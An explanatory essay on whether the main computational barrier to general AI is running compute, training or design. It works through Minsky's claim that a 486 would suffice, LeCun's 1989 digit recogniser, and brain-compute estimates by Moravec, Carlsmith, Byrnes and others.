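# Is learning, rather than processing power, the main computational barrier to general AI?

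## The costs of designing, training and running an intelligent program

General AI means a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. People credit Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, with saying that such a system could run on a 486, a personal computer processor that Intel launched in 1989. If he was right, ordinary computers have been fast enough for more than thirty years, and the obstacle must be either teaching the program or knowing how to write it.

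Part of the disagreement comes from the word "cost", which can refer to three separate things in a program that learns. Running compute, also called inference, is the computation needed each time the system is used after it has learned. Training compute is the total computation used to make the system learn. Design search is the trial and error by which evolution or researchers find a good learning system. A program whose rules are all written by hand needs no training compute, so all the work before its first use is design.

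### A digit recogniser from 1989

Designing, training and running even a very small program take different amounts of work. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) described a neural network that read digits from zip codes on mail passing through Buffalo, New York. A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection multiplies the number coming in by a weight, and each unit adds up what it receives and passes on a result. The weights are the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. The zip code network took in an image of 16 by 16 pixels and had ten outputs, one per digit.

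The team trained the network on 7,291 handwritten digits and 2,549 printed ones, each labelled with the right answer. Back-propagation, the method in the paper's title, calculates how much each parameter contributed to an error and adjusts them all in the direction that reduces it. Thirty passes through these digits, plus a test at the end, took about three days on a SPARCstation 1, a Sun workstation of the time. The trained network misread 3.4% of 2,707 digits not used in training.

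Running the trained network took little computation. Le Cun and colleagues put it on a signal-processing board in a PC with a camera attached, where it read 10 to 12 digits a second. Scaling each digit to the standard size took most of that time. When the digits were already scaled, the board processed more than 30 a second.

The design effort is harder to measure. A fully connected network would have had far too many parameters to cope with unfamiliar handwriting, so the team built in what they knew about shapes. Each unit in the first layer takes input from a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, and 576 such units share a single set of 26 weights, so a stroke detector that is useful in one part of the image works everywhere in it. With this sharing, the network's 98,442 connections used 2,578 parameters. The idea of sharing weights was already in print in 1986, and the layered plan resembled a network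 that Fukushima and Miyake had published in 1982. The team also drew on their own earlier work, pruning a network with four times as many parameters to get the final one.

Researchers must train a design to find out whether it is any good, so a search through fifty designs requires at least fifty training runs. At three days each, fifty runs take five months of workstation time, not counting the time researchers spend thinking. Le Cun and colleagues give no total for their search.

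Karpathy (2022) measured the effect of some of the design knowledge that was missing in 1989. He rebuilt the larger predecessor, which had also needed three days on a workstation, and trained it on a laptop in about 90 seconds. The original data have probably been lost, so he used shrunken digits from a later collection. His copy misread 82 of 2,007 test digits. He reduced this to 32 by adding ideas from the intervening 33 years, including a better measure of error, training images shifted by a pixel, and dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network cannot depend on any one of them.

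Training would have taken almost 12 days on the old workstation instead of three, but the computation needed to read a digit would not have changed. Karpathy chose the changes while watching the test score, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is. Even so, researchers could have built a much better digit reader on the hardware of the time if they had known how. He soon ran out of easy improvements, though, and expected further large gains to need a bigger network and therefore a bigger computer.

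### Units of computation and memory

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP count the total work in a job, and FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measure the speed of a machine. A connection in a network costs two FLOP, one multiplication and one addition, so the digit recogniser needs about 200,000 FLOP to read a digit. Learning from a digit costs roughly three times as much as reading it, because working out the corrections takes about twice the arithmetic of the reading itself. Thirty passes through 9,840 digits make 295,200 presentations, and the training compute comes to

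295,200 × 3 × 200,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP,

where 10¹¹ is a 1 followed by 11 zeros.

This rough count is fairly close to the reported running time. In *Performance of Various Computers Using Standard Linear Equations Software*, Dongarra (1993) compared about a hundred machines on the same kind of algebra problem and listed the SPARCstation 1 at 1.4 million FLOP/s. At that speed the arithmetic alone takes 35 hours, about half of the three days reported. Some gap is normal, since real programs spend much of their time waiting for memory and doing other work besides arithmetic.

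A manufacturer's peak speed is a poor guide to how fast a machine will run programs. Dongarra compares it to a "speed of light" that no program will exceed. The board in the digit reader had a peak of 12.5 million multiply-and-add pairs per second, and reading thirty digits a second used about a quarter of that.

Older estimates of the computing power AI would need are often in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. An instruction is any elementary step of a processor, such as comparing two whole numbers or fetching one from memory. In practice, a MIPS figure is often a computer's score on a standard program called Dhrystone divided by 1,757, the score of the VAX 11/780, a 1970s minicomputer.

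The machine also needs enough memory to hold the program's parameters. A parameter commonly takes four bytes, or fewer if the programmer accepts less precise numbers, so the digit recogniser fits in about 10 kilobytes. Training takes more memory than running, because the machine has to store intermediate results and corrections as well as the parameters.

Language models read and write text in tokens, units somewhat shorter than a word on average. In the simplest kind of language model, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the number of operations needed to process a token is about twice the number of parameters. The digit recogniser does far more computation for each parameter it stores, because it uses each one in about 38 connections.

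### The 486

Intel announced the 486 in April 1989, and the first computers built around it appeared late that year. Production continued until 2007, in its last years for industrial equipment. Intel's own versions ran at 16 to 100 MHz. According to Intel's *32-Bit Processor Benchmarks*, a 20 MHz model reached 16.5 MIPS, a 33 MHz model 26.9 and a 66 MHz model 54.5.

The chip was much slower with fractional numbers. Dongarra lists 33 MHz systems at 1.1 to 1.4 million FLOP/s, depending mostly on which compiler translated the test program, and a 66 MHz system at 2.4 million. The cheaper SX versions had no working floating-point unit, the circuit that handles fractional numbers, so they had to do this arithmetic in software unless they had an add-on chip. The top chip in the family was the Am5x86, released in 1995 by Intel's rival AMD. Aburto's *Linpackc* lists it at about 4.2 million FLOP/s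 with 64-bit numbers, the length Dongarra used, and 5.7 million with 32-bit numbers.

Neural networks work well with numbers of 32 bits or fewer. If Intel's 66 MHz chip gained as much from the shorter format as AMD's did, it would have reached about 3.2 million FLOP/s. So 3 million FLOP/s is a reasonable estimate for a good 486, though it is more than double what a 33 MHz machine achieved.

The same 66 MHz chip scores 54.5 MIPS but only 2.4 million FLOP/s. Treating the two measures as interchangeable would overstate its speed at running neural networks about twentyfold. MIPS is the relevant measure for programs made of rules and symbols, which do little floating-point arithmetic.

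With 32-bit addresses, the 486 could address 2³² bytes (4 GB) of memory, but personal computers of the period had far less. Intel ran its own benchmarks on machines with 8 MB, so a 486 with 16 MB was generously equipped, with 1/256 of the memory it could address.

From here on, "a 486" means a machine with 3 million FLOP/s and 16 MB of memory. It could recognize about 15 digits a second with the 1989 network and train that network in about 16 hours. Its memory could hold about 4 million four-byte parameters, if nothing else needs space. A language model of that size would take nearly three seconds per token. With the full 4 GB, the model could have a billion parameters, but each token would take about 12 minutes. Running continuously for a year, a 486 could perform roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP.

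Training requires a total amount of computation, which slow hardware can still reach if it runs for longer or if the work is shared among many machines. Running the trained program usually has a deadline, however, and a system that needs 12 minutes per token cannot hold a conversation.

### Two senses of "main barrier"

People who agree on all of these figures can still disagree about the main barrier to general AI. "Main barrier" can mean the resource that would still be missing if all the others were free, or the one that takes the largest share of the budget.

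Suppose a post office runs the digit recogniser all year at ten digits a second. Reading digits would use as much computation as the training run in about a day, and around 350 times as much by the end of the year. Running the network would then account for nearly all the computation used, but this was hardly what held digit recognition back, since a board in a PC could supply it. Even unlimited computation for running the recogniser would have been useless to the post office without a trained network.

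The test of making everything else free has a weakness because one resource can replace another. With unlimited computation, a researcher could try designs blindly until one worked, so ignorance would no longer be a barrier. Similarly, a programmer with complete knowledge could write down the finished parameters and skip training. The test is useful only if "free" means something like a thousand times more plentiful, so that brute force still has limits.

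There are three views about the main barrier to general AI. People who take the 486 remark seriously think a small machine would be enough, but nobody has yet written the right program for it. Others think a mind needs hardware roughly as powerful as the brain, so the barrier is the computing power to run it. A third group expects a finished mind to need fairly modest resources to run, and thinks most of the resources go into the learning that produces it.

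The main barrier to general AI may be a lack of ideas or data rather than of computation. A design search uses computation to find ideas, but a field can also lack an idea for decades while its computers sit idle. *"Not Enough Stuff" arguments in AI*, a page from Humphrys Computing, lists data among the things people have said AI needs more of, along with speed, larger networks, a childhood's worth of learning time and a greater diversity of parts within the mind. It concludes that those who asked for more have largely been right.

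A shortage of data is easy to confuse with a shortage of training compute, because a machine has to process every extra example. When Karpathy enlarged his training set about sevenfold and kept the 1989 method, the misreadings fell from 82 to 54. He had already found that extra passes through the small set did little, so the improvement came from the new examples. But with the larger set and 100 passes instead of 23, the network also processed about 30 times as many examples, counting repeats.

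## The view that a 486 would be enough with the right program

### What Minsky and McCarthy wrote

Minsky's remark about the 486 has no known original source. It may come from a talk or conversation, so his published writing is a safer guide to what he thought.

The closest report is secondhand. Foresight Institute's *hepp human equivalent processing power*, which reproduces a passage from J. Storrs Hall's 2007 book *Beyond AI*, describes Minsky as insisting that the processing power of the day was adequate for AI. Hall took this to mean a top-end PC, which he put at 10¹¹ operations a second. That is about 1,800 times the instruction rate of a 66 MHz 486, so the passage isn't evidence that Minsky thought a 486 was enough. It does suggest how the remark could have arisen, since someone who always thought the current PC was fast enough would have been talking about a 486 around 1990.

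Minsky himself attributed AI's stall to a lack of knowledge and to the design of programs, and did not mention slow computers. He was writing in May 2003 on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, in a thread by rick++ (2003), *"father" of A.I. bashes kids*. He wrote that programmers had to build an almost entirely new system for each new kind of problem because none of their programs had common-sense knowledge. The programs also could not examine their own performance. He thought only one major researcher, Douglas Lenat, had worked intensively on giving a computer common sense. Lenat's system, CYC, used knowledge that people had compiled by hand, and it still had far too little to compete with a two- or three-year-old.

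Other researchers had tried to build what Minsky called baby machines, which were supposed to learn from experience. He thought these machines had failed because they started with poor methods of learning. "You cannot teach algebra to a cat," he wrote, whereas human infants come equipped to think about why they succeeded or failed. He made a similar complaint about neural networks. These have since achieved much more than he expected, on machines far more powerful than a 486, so his explanation was at best incomplete.

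Minsky thought a good method of learning would improve itself. In *Why People Think Computers Can't*, Minsky (1982) described learning as a set of skills that people build up over time. A child who finds a better way to learn can use it to find still better ones, which he thought could lead to exponential growth. *Resourcefulness*, a draft book chapter (Minsky, 2005), lists some of these skills: adding rules about what to do in a situation, finding better ways to search, learning to prevent mistakes, and making new kinds of analogies. If he was right, a small program with a good start could teach itself a great deal. He gave no measurements of how fast this growth would be or when it would level off.

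Minsky also gave STUDENT, a program Daniel Bobrow wrote in 1965, as an example of how far a few simple tricks can go. It solved high-school algebra problems stated in words, using a couple of hundred facts about wording, such as that "is" usually means "equals". It had no information about what an uncle is, and treated "Bill's father's uncle" merely as a phrase resembling "Bill's father". Minsky suspected that what people call meaning is also a bag of tricks, with many more connections between them.

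But hardware did influence his choice of methods. He told an interviewer in 1981 that he had dropped large learning networks partly because he could not afford the neurons. Someone who has set aside the methods that need the most hardware will more easily believe that hardware is not the problem.

John McCarthy, another founder of AI research, similarly wrote in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) that he thought the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough, if only people had known how to program them. He did not say which machines he meant, but computers of the late 1970s ranged from the VAX 11/780, at 1 MIPS, to the Cray-1 supercomputer, which by Hall's figures performed about 100 million operations a second. At 54.5 MIPS, a good 486 was much faster than the VAX and about half as fast as the Cray.

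He argued that if a computer needs a lot of computation to do a task as well as a person, its designers do not understand the mechanisms that would do it efficiently. He gave the example of chess, where people divide a position into parts, analyse each part and then consider how the parts affect one another. Chess programs looked at the position as a whole and made up for this by doing thousands of times as much computation as people, or many millions of times as much in the case of IBM's Deep Blue.

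This argument depends on people needing little computation to do the task. A chess player consciously examines few positions, but picking out the promising ones may take an enormous amount of unconscious computation. The roboticist Hans Moravec raised this problem in an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, printed in Hanson (1998), *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*. Moravec thought that McCarthy, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had tried to reproduce only the conscious surface of thought, and that the intuition underneath needs trillions of operations a second and terabytes of knowledge.

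According to Moravec, McCarthy and others did not believe that AI needed more computing power, and they passed this attitude on to generations of students, especially those working on abstract reasoning. He thought this attitude was a minor reason why AI had so little computing power, and that the major reason was that the field could not afford supercomputers.

Hanson replied that many researchers had deliberately avoided problems such as vision and speech, which they expected to need fast machines, and had chosen problems they thought were limited by a lack of knowledge. He asked for evidence that computing power was holding back progress on these problems too. Moravec did not really provide any. He thought computing power determined the rate of progress under current conditions, but agreed that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got vastly more of it. But Hanson's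 point also weakens McCarthy's side. People who work on problems that need little computation will seldom run short of it, so their experience is poor evidence about what general AI would need.

### Yudkowsky's smaller machine

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, as saying that a superintelligence could probably get human-level intelligence at human speed out of a 286, Intel's 1982 processor, perhaps with less fine control of movement. He also says he would not be surprised if human ingenuity eventually got general AI running on a home computer from 1995, after something like a hundred or a thousand years of work. Such a computer might well have contained a 486, since AMD released its fastest 486 that year.

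*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* reports no written justification for either claim. Its own position is milder, giving a 75% chance that a high-end gaming PC from January 2023 could run a human-level system at human speed.

### The argument step by step

Minsky and McCarthy never set out a full argument for the 486, but their writings suggest one:

1. People's abilities come mainly from good methods and well-organised knowledge, rather than from a huge number of elementary operations.
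2. An adult's knowledge is small enough to fit in the memory and discs of a 486.
3. A program with good methods would use only a small part of this knowledge at a time, so a 486 could run it at roughly human speed.
4. A 486 could therefore run general AI if it had the right program.

Step 3 matters most and has the least evidence. Whether it is plausible depends on the kind of program. At 54.5 MIPS, a program that speaks two or three words a second can run about 20 million instructions per word. If it finds facts through an index, and each lookup takes a thousand instructions, it could look up 20,000 facts per word. That seems ample for a program made of rules and symbols.

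On a 486, a neural network that uses every parameter for every token can store far less knowledge than a program that retrieves only a few relevant items. At 3 million FLOP/s and three tokens a second, a 486 can perform a million FLOP per token, which is enough for only half a million parameters. The 486 view is therefore much easier to believe if thinking consists of retrieving a few relevant items than if it uses everything a person knows for each word. CYC was an attempt to supply the knowledge for a retrieval program, and by Minsky's own account it fell far short of a small child.

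A compact program may also take a very long time to run, so evidence that a mind needs little storage is not evidence that it could run on a slow processor. The physicist Hsu (2009) gives an example in *Eric Baum*, a commentary on Baum's book *What Is Thought?*. The basic equations of particle physics fit on a sheet of paper, but they would be little help in designing a jet, because nobody could carry out the calculation.

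### Whether the knowledge would fit

The best support for step 2 comes from the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who estimated that people retain about two bits a second. A bit is a single yes-or-no choice, and eight of them make a byte. Minsky used the estimate in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994). Twelve hours have 43,200 seconds and a hundred years have about 36,500 days, so someone who learned at this rate for twelve hours a day over a century would accumulate

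2 × 43,200 × 36,500 ≈ 3.2 × 10⁹ bits,

or about 400 MB. A compact disc can hold this.

Alan Turing had already suggested a figure of the same order in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought a machine would need about a billion bits of storage to pass as a person in a typed conversation.

The 16 MB of a well-equipped 486 would not be enough for either. At Landauer's rate, it would be full after a little over four years. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* makes this objection to Yudkowsky's 286, which cannot address more than 16 MB. The paper argues that the world is probably too complicated for 16 MB of stored knowledge, and that the chip is too slow to work out missing knowledge each time it is needed.

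A 486 can get around part of this problem. It can address 4 GB of memory, and its owner can attach a hard disc or a CD-ROM drive. Early CD-ROM drives read about 150 kilobytes a second, so reading all 400 MB would take about 45 minutes. The program would therefore have to know where to look, which is step 3 again.

Other estimates of what a mind has to store are much larger:

| Estimate | Storage | Multiple of 16 MB |
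|---|---|---|
| Turing, for a typed conversation | 125 MB | about 7 |
| Landauer's rate over a hundred years | about 400 MB | about 23 |
| *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, upper limit for what a brain has learned | 12.5 GB | about 750 |
| Moravec, in his reply to Hanson | at least 1 TB | about 60,000 |

Landauer based his estimate on tests of what people remember. These probably miss much of the skill in walking or recognising a voice, and they leave out whatever people are born with. But even 12.5 GB would fit on about twenty compact discs. Only Moravec's figure is large enough to put the knowledge clearly out of reach, and he gave no calculation for it in the exchange with Hanson.

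*Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* applies the memory objection to a much smaller machine, the Commodore 64, a home computer with 64 kilobytes of memory. In one example, a molecular simulation needs 36 bytes to describe each particle. If the particles form a cube with ten along each side, storing the simulation's beginning and end takes 72,000 bytes, which is more than the Commodore has. With 16 MB, the cube could have 61 particles along each side, so the objection, though convincing for the Commodore, is far less convincing for a 486.

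### Keeping up with a camera

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* also reports the objection that a 286 is too slow to process camera images in real time, because the system would have to do at least a few operations on every pixel of every image.

Suppose a 12.5 MHz 286 has to catch a ball thrown from across a room, and needs three grey images of 320 by 240 pixels to work out where the ball is going. A simple filter that combines each pixel with its neighbours takes nine multiplications and nine additions per pixel. This arithmetic takes the chip 14.4 microseconds per pixel, or 1.1 seconds for the 76,800 pixels in one image. The ball would land before the chip finished filtering all three images, which takes 3.3 seconds.

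A good programmer would avoid most of this work. Filtering one pixel in sixteen takes about 0.07 seconds and may be enough to find the person throwing. The program can then process only a small area around the ball in the later images. Human vision saves effort in a similar way, since only about one degree at the centre of the visual field is really sharp.

Minsky thought that expectations save people even more effort. Someone walking into a room already assumes that it has four walls and fits what they see into this stored model, so the brain does not have to recognise every object again whenever the head moves. He argued that vision would otherwise be unbearably slow.

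These shortcuts work well for catching a ball because the program only has to find a known object. Recognising arbitrary objects takes more computation. The 1989 digit recogniser uses about 780 FLOP per pixel on small images, and it distinguishes only ten shapes. At that rate, a 486 would need 20 seconds to process an image of 320 by 240 pixels, or a little over a second if it processed only one pixel in sixteen. Moravec estimated the work of the retina alone at a billion operations a second, about eighteen times the 486's instruction rate.

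A 486 therefore probably could not see as people do, even with a very clever program. This weakens Minsky's remark only somewhat, because much of the intellectual work people do doesn't require vision. A program that could prove theorems or draft contracts from typed instructions would be a big step towards general AI.

### A machine that thinks slowly

A defender of small machines could also accept an AI that thinks more slowly than a person. A member of a mailing list asked what good a human-level AI would be if it ran a million times slower than a person. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Hofstadter Symposium*, answered that it would be very useful, because it could still rewrite its own program, however slowly, and would run much faster on the next year's hardware.

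At that speed, one minute of human thought would take nearly two years. A system this slow could not do a person's job, and improving itself even once might take longer than waiting for a better computer.

Without a speed requirement, the claim is also nearly trivial. As McCarthy notes, computers can simulate any kind of machine, so a 486 with enough storage and unlimited time could run any program that a supercomputer can. Minsky's remark is interesting only if it means that a 486 could think at something like a useful speed.

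### Where the program would come from

Everything so far concerns the compute needed to run a mind. A 486 that could run a trained mind might still be far too weak to train one, but a much larger computer could do the training and copy the result onto the 486.

Turing wrote about a thousand binary digits of program a day, and he estimated that at this rate about sixty people working steadily for fifty years could write his billion-bit program by hand, if they threw nothing away. He wanted a quicker method and proposed a "child machine", a simpler program that people would then educate. McCarthy expected a child machine to work eventually, but in 2007 he thought that programs could not yet learn much of what a child learns from physical experience, or understand language well enough to learn much by reading.

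Evolution also produced much of the mind's design before any child started learning. Hsu describes Baum's view that the mind is a compact program, largely set by DNA, which evolution found with a tremendous amount of computation. Hsu adds that most estimates of the computing power AI needs cover only simulating a brain, not evolving one. Yudkowsky's hundred or thousand years of human ingenuity is a guess at how long researchers would need for a similar design search.

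Someone can believe both that a 486 would be enough for general AI and that learning is the main barrier to it. Minsky came close to believing both, since he blamed the failure of baby machines on their poor learning methods.

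## The view that running a brain-sized mind is the obstacle

### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Hans Moravec thought that even a very efficient program would need a computer about as powerful as the brain, and that no ordinary computer of the 1990s came close. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), he tried to measure the gap. He started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs could already do similar work.

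The retina sends signals to the brain along about a million fibres. Each fibre signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images a second. Vision programs took about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina would take

100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS. Moravec put the volume of the brain at about 100,000 times that of the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much work per cubic centimetre, the whole brain is worth 100 million MIPS.

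A 66 MHz 486, at 54.5 MIPS, falls short of this by a factor of about 1.8 million, so it would need three weeks to compute one second of thought. Its memory falls even further short. Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. That is 100 million megabytes, about six million times the 16 MB of a well-equipped 486.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's processing power against chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer. This is a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Garry Kasparov, whom Deep Blue beat in 1997, could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but Moravec had no independent measurement of that fraction.

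Later chess programs weaken the comparison further. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano as saying in 2018 that a brain much smaller than an insect's is enough to play chess much better than a human. The network in a program such as AlphaZero probably has fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honey bee has perhaps a billion synapses. Deep Blue's speed may therefore reflect its wasteful method more than the difficulty of chess, as McCarthy complained.

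The best supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS, and Moravec expected their successors ten years later to be more than powerful enough for a mind. He did not expect anyone to use them for this, since a $20 million machine would do the work of one person. He thought human-level machines would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000. At the rate computers were improving, they would reach that price in the 2020s.

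### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Many AI researchers thought this date absurdly early, given how little the field had achieved in fifty years. Moravec answered that for thirty of those years, their programs had hardly gained any computing power. In the 1970s, most AI research used PDP-10 computers, which ran at just under 1 MIPS. The $100,000 VAX of the early 1980s ran at 1 MIPS, as did the $10,000 workstations that followed. More researchers could have a computer, but each program still ran at about the same speed, while computing power in general grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990.

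On this account, a 33 MHz 486 was about 27 times faster than the machines most AI researchers had used until then, so the researchers' lack of success is weak evidence about what a 486 could do.

After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998 and, according to *AI's Sudden Boil*, 1,000 MIPS in 2000. Programs began to recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country. In 1996 the program EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to settle for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, and a 1-MIPS machine would have needed nearly five years. But 50 MIPS is about the speed of a good 486, so this example partly supports both sides.

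Other things besides machine speed changed in these years. Sphinx II, a 1992 speech recogniser, ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of special circuitry, but it had also learned from hundreds of hours of speech by thousands of volunteers. The timing alone is not enough to determine how much of its success came from the circuitry and how much from the recordings.

### What Hanson and Sandberg disputed

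Hanson's objection about fields limited by knowledge applies to this history too, because Moravec took his examples from fields such as chess and speech, where faster machines would help. Moravec hoped that a commercial robot industry would gather the knowledge that other fields lacked.

Hanson also argued that if computing power sets the pace, as Moravec claimed, the field should dismiss most of its researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec responded with a simple model in which a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year, the workstation starts at 100 MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. In this model, a thousand researchers with one workstation each would have 100-million-MIPS machines in year 20, while ten researchers with supercomputers costing $10 million a year each would have them in year 14.

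However, Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in time. Many discoveries depend on luck, he wrote, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". His doubt supports much of Hanson's argument, because the supercomputers save six years only if the design search keeps up. Hanson pointed out that the model did not include how many trials would be needed or the resources each would take. Without those figures, the model cannot show whether computers or researchers would be the limit.

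Another commentator, Włodzisław Duch, mentioned the Fifth Generation project, which emphasised how many logical inferences per second its machines would make but produced little. Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse, whose brain is only a thousand times smaller than a person's, could achieve human intelligence. But a mouse's brain may also differ in design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

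Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina was representative of the brain. The retina is flat and highly specialised, while the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that may do more computing in the same space. He divided the cortex into about 10⁸ groups of neurons with 10¹⁴ links between them, and assumed about 100 signals a second on each link. At one instruction per signal, that is 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

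Sandberg thought that counting neurons would also raise the estimate, but his own numbers lower it. He said the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would put it at only 1 to 10 million MIPS. Moravec preferred to scale by volume, because evolution can build two small neurons with the resources needed for one large one. He accepted that the retina might do more or less computing per unit of volume than the rest of the brain, so his figure could be too high or too low.

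### Carlsmith's range

The most thorough later estimate is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts to estimate a processing speed that would be enough for any mental task people can do, given the right software.

He gave most weight to a method that counts signals between neurons. A neuron fires brief electrical pulses, called spikes, which affect other neurons through synapses. Carlsmith assumed 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving between 0.1 and 1 spike a second. In the simplest models, each arriving spike costs about 1 FLOP, and he allowed up to 100 for possible complications:

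- Low end: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s
- High end: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Joe Carlsmith found that computing when each neuron fires and computing how synapses change during learning would probably take similar amounts of computation. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough for a brain-sized mind, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%.

The true figure could still lie well outside the main range. One detailed model of a single neuron, scaled up to the whole brain, would need about 10²¹ FLOP/s. Neuroscience also offers few ways to check such models. Researchers have had a map of a small worm's 302 neurons since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations.

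On the other hand, counting small parts can greatly overstate how much computation a machine does. Carlsmith applied this method to the V100, an AI chip, as if he did not know how it worked. The chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at 10⁹ cycles a second, so allowing 1 FLOP per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. It actually performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the method overestimates by a factor of 200,000. He found the reasons for expecting lower numbers for the brain stronger than those for expecting higher ones.

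Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, also revisited the retina and noted that it does much more than detect edges and motion. It can also anticipate movement and adapt to changing light. Based on neural networks that predict its output, the retina alone may need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. The whole brain is 1,000 to a million times larger, depending on whether one scales by volume, neurons, energy or another measure. Estimates from the retina can therefore range from 10¹² to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which makes them a poor basis for a forecast.

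Even a perfect estimate of this kind would not refute Minsky's remark. Carlsmith compares the problem to counting the bricks in the only bridge you know. You would learn how many bricks are enough for a bridge, but a better design might need far fewer.

### One graphics card or a hundred

Steven Byrnes started from Carlsmith's figures but argued that AGI would need less computing power. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he used the lower synapse count and 1 FLOP per spike, which gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. He thought even this was far more than necessary, because a programmer who understood how the brain learns would not have to simulate its neurons.

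Byrnes illustrates this with the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990. A programmer who wanted to imitate it perfectly needed a 3 GHz PC, but less exact programs had run the same games on 25 MHz PCs in the 1990s. He suggests that avoiding a neuron-by-neuron simulation might save a factor of 100, though he gives no calculation.

The RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, can perform 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s and read its memory at 1,000 GB a second. If everything an adult has learned takes up about 10 GB, as he originally estimated, the card could read all of it 100 times a second.

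In 2024 Byrnes raised his upper limit on how much information people store to about 100 GB, partly because of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. That is more than the card's own 24 GB of memory can hold. Byrnes was still 75% confident that a single gaming PC would be enough, because he thinks people use only a small part of their knowledge at any moment.

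Jacob Cannell replied in the comments on Byrnes's essay that one card would be about a hundred times too slow. He accepted that 10¹⁴ spikes pass through synapses per second. But a graphics card reaches its top speed only when it multiplies large, full grids of numbers, and each neuron connects to only a small share of its neighbours, so a full grid would consist mostly of zeros. By Cannell's estimate, the card would have to process 10¹⁵ entries a hundred times a second, which takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

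A program could skip the zeros, but then memory bandwidth becomes the limit. The program has to fetch about one byte for every operation, or 10¹⁴ bytes a second. One RTX 4090 can fetch 10¹², so Cannell concluded that the job would take a hundred cards.

This objection depends on whether the machine has to store all the synapses. Byrnes thinks it could work from a much smaller, compressed store of knowledge. Cannell answers that compressed information usually takes more computation to use. For example, a small neural network can store a three-dimensional scene, but the program has to use every parameter to look up a single point. An index takes up more space but finds the point in a few steps.

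Byrnes doubts that the brain saves much computation this way. He estimated that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, uses about a tenth as much computation per "thought" as the brain's language areas. Cannell estimated that the two use roughly the same amount. Both comparisons are weak evidence because there is no agreement on what counts as one thought.

For the 486, it hardly matters which of them is right:

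| Estimate | Speed needed | Time a 486 needs for one second of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, with the hundredfold saving | 10¹² FLOP/s | about 4 days |
| Moravec | 100 million MIPS | about 3 weeks |
| Carlsmith, low end | 10¹³ FLOP/s | about 5½ weeks |
| Byrnes, upper limit | 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | about a year |
| Sandberg | 10 billion MIPS | about 6 years |
| Carlsmith, best guess | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | about 11 years |
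| Carlsmith, high end | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | about 1,000 years |

### What fast machines did not produce

Computers that meet most of these estimates have existed for years. In 2020 a V100 cost about $10,000, so ten of them offered a nominal 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for about $100,000. The Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, performed 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, four times the top of Carlsmith's main range. By January 2023 an ordinary gaming PC could have an RTX 4090. If one FLOP counts as roughly one instruction, such a PC comes close to Moravec's 100 million MIPS in the decade he predicted.

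By Carlsmith's best guess, ten V100s were probably fast enough to run a human-level system in 2020, but there was no such program to run on them. He had warned that creating and training the system would be a substantial further challenge. If speed was the only thing missing in 2020, a mind must need more processing power than even Fugaku could provide.

Moravec's own claim was more modest. He expected programs to improve through years of trial and error once many researchers had fast machines, so a delay between getting the hardware and building the mind does not refute him. But he never said how long a delay would suggest that something else was holding AI back.

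Moravec also expected faster computers to change how people made programs. According to him, the good text readers of the late 1980s ran on 10-MIPS machines and depended on rules programmers wrote by hand. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. He predicted that large computers, perhaps a thousand times more powerful than the one in a robot, would do the learning at the factory, and that manufacturers would copy the results into cheap robots.

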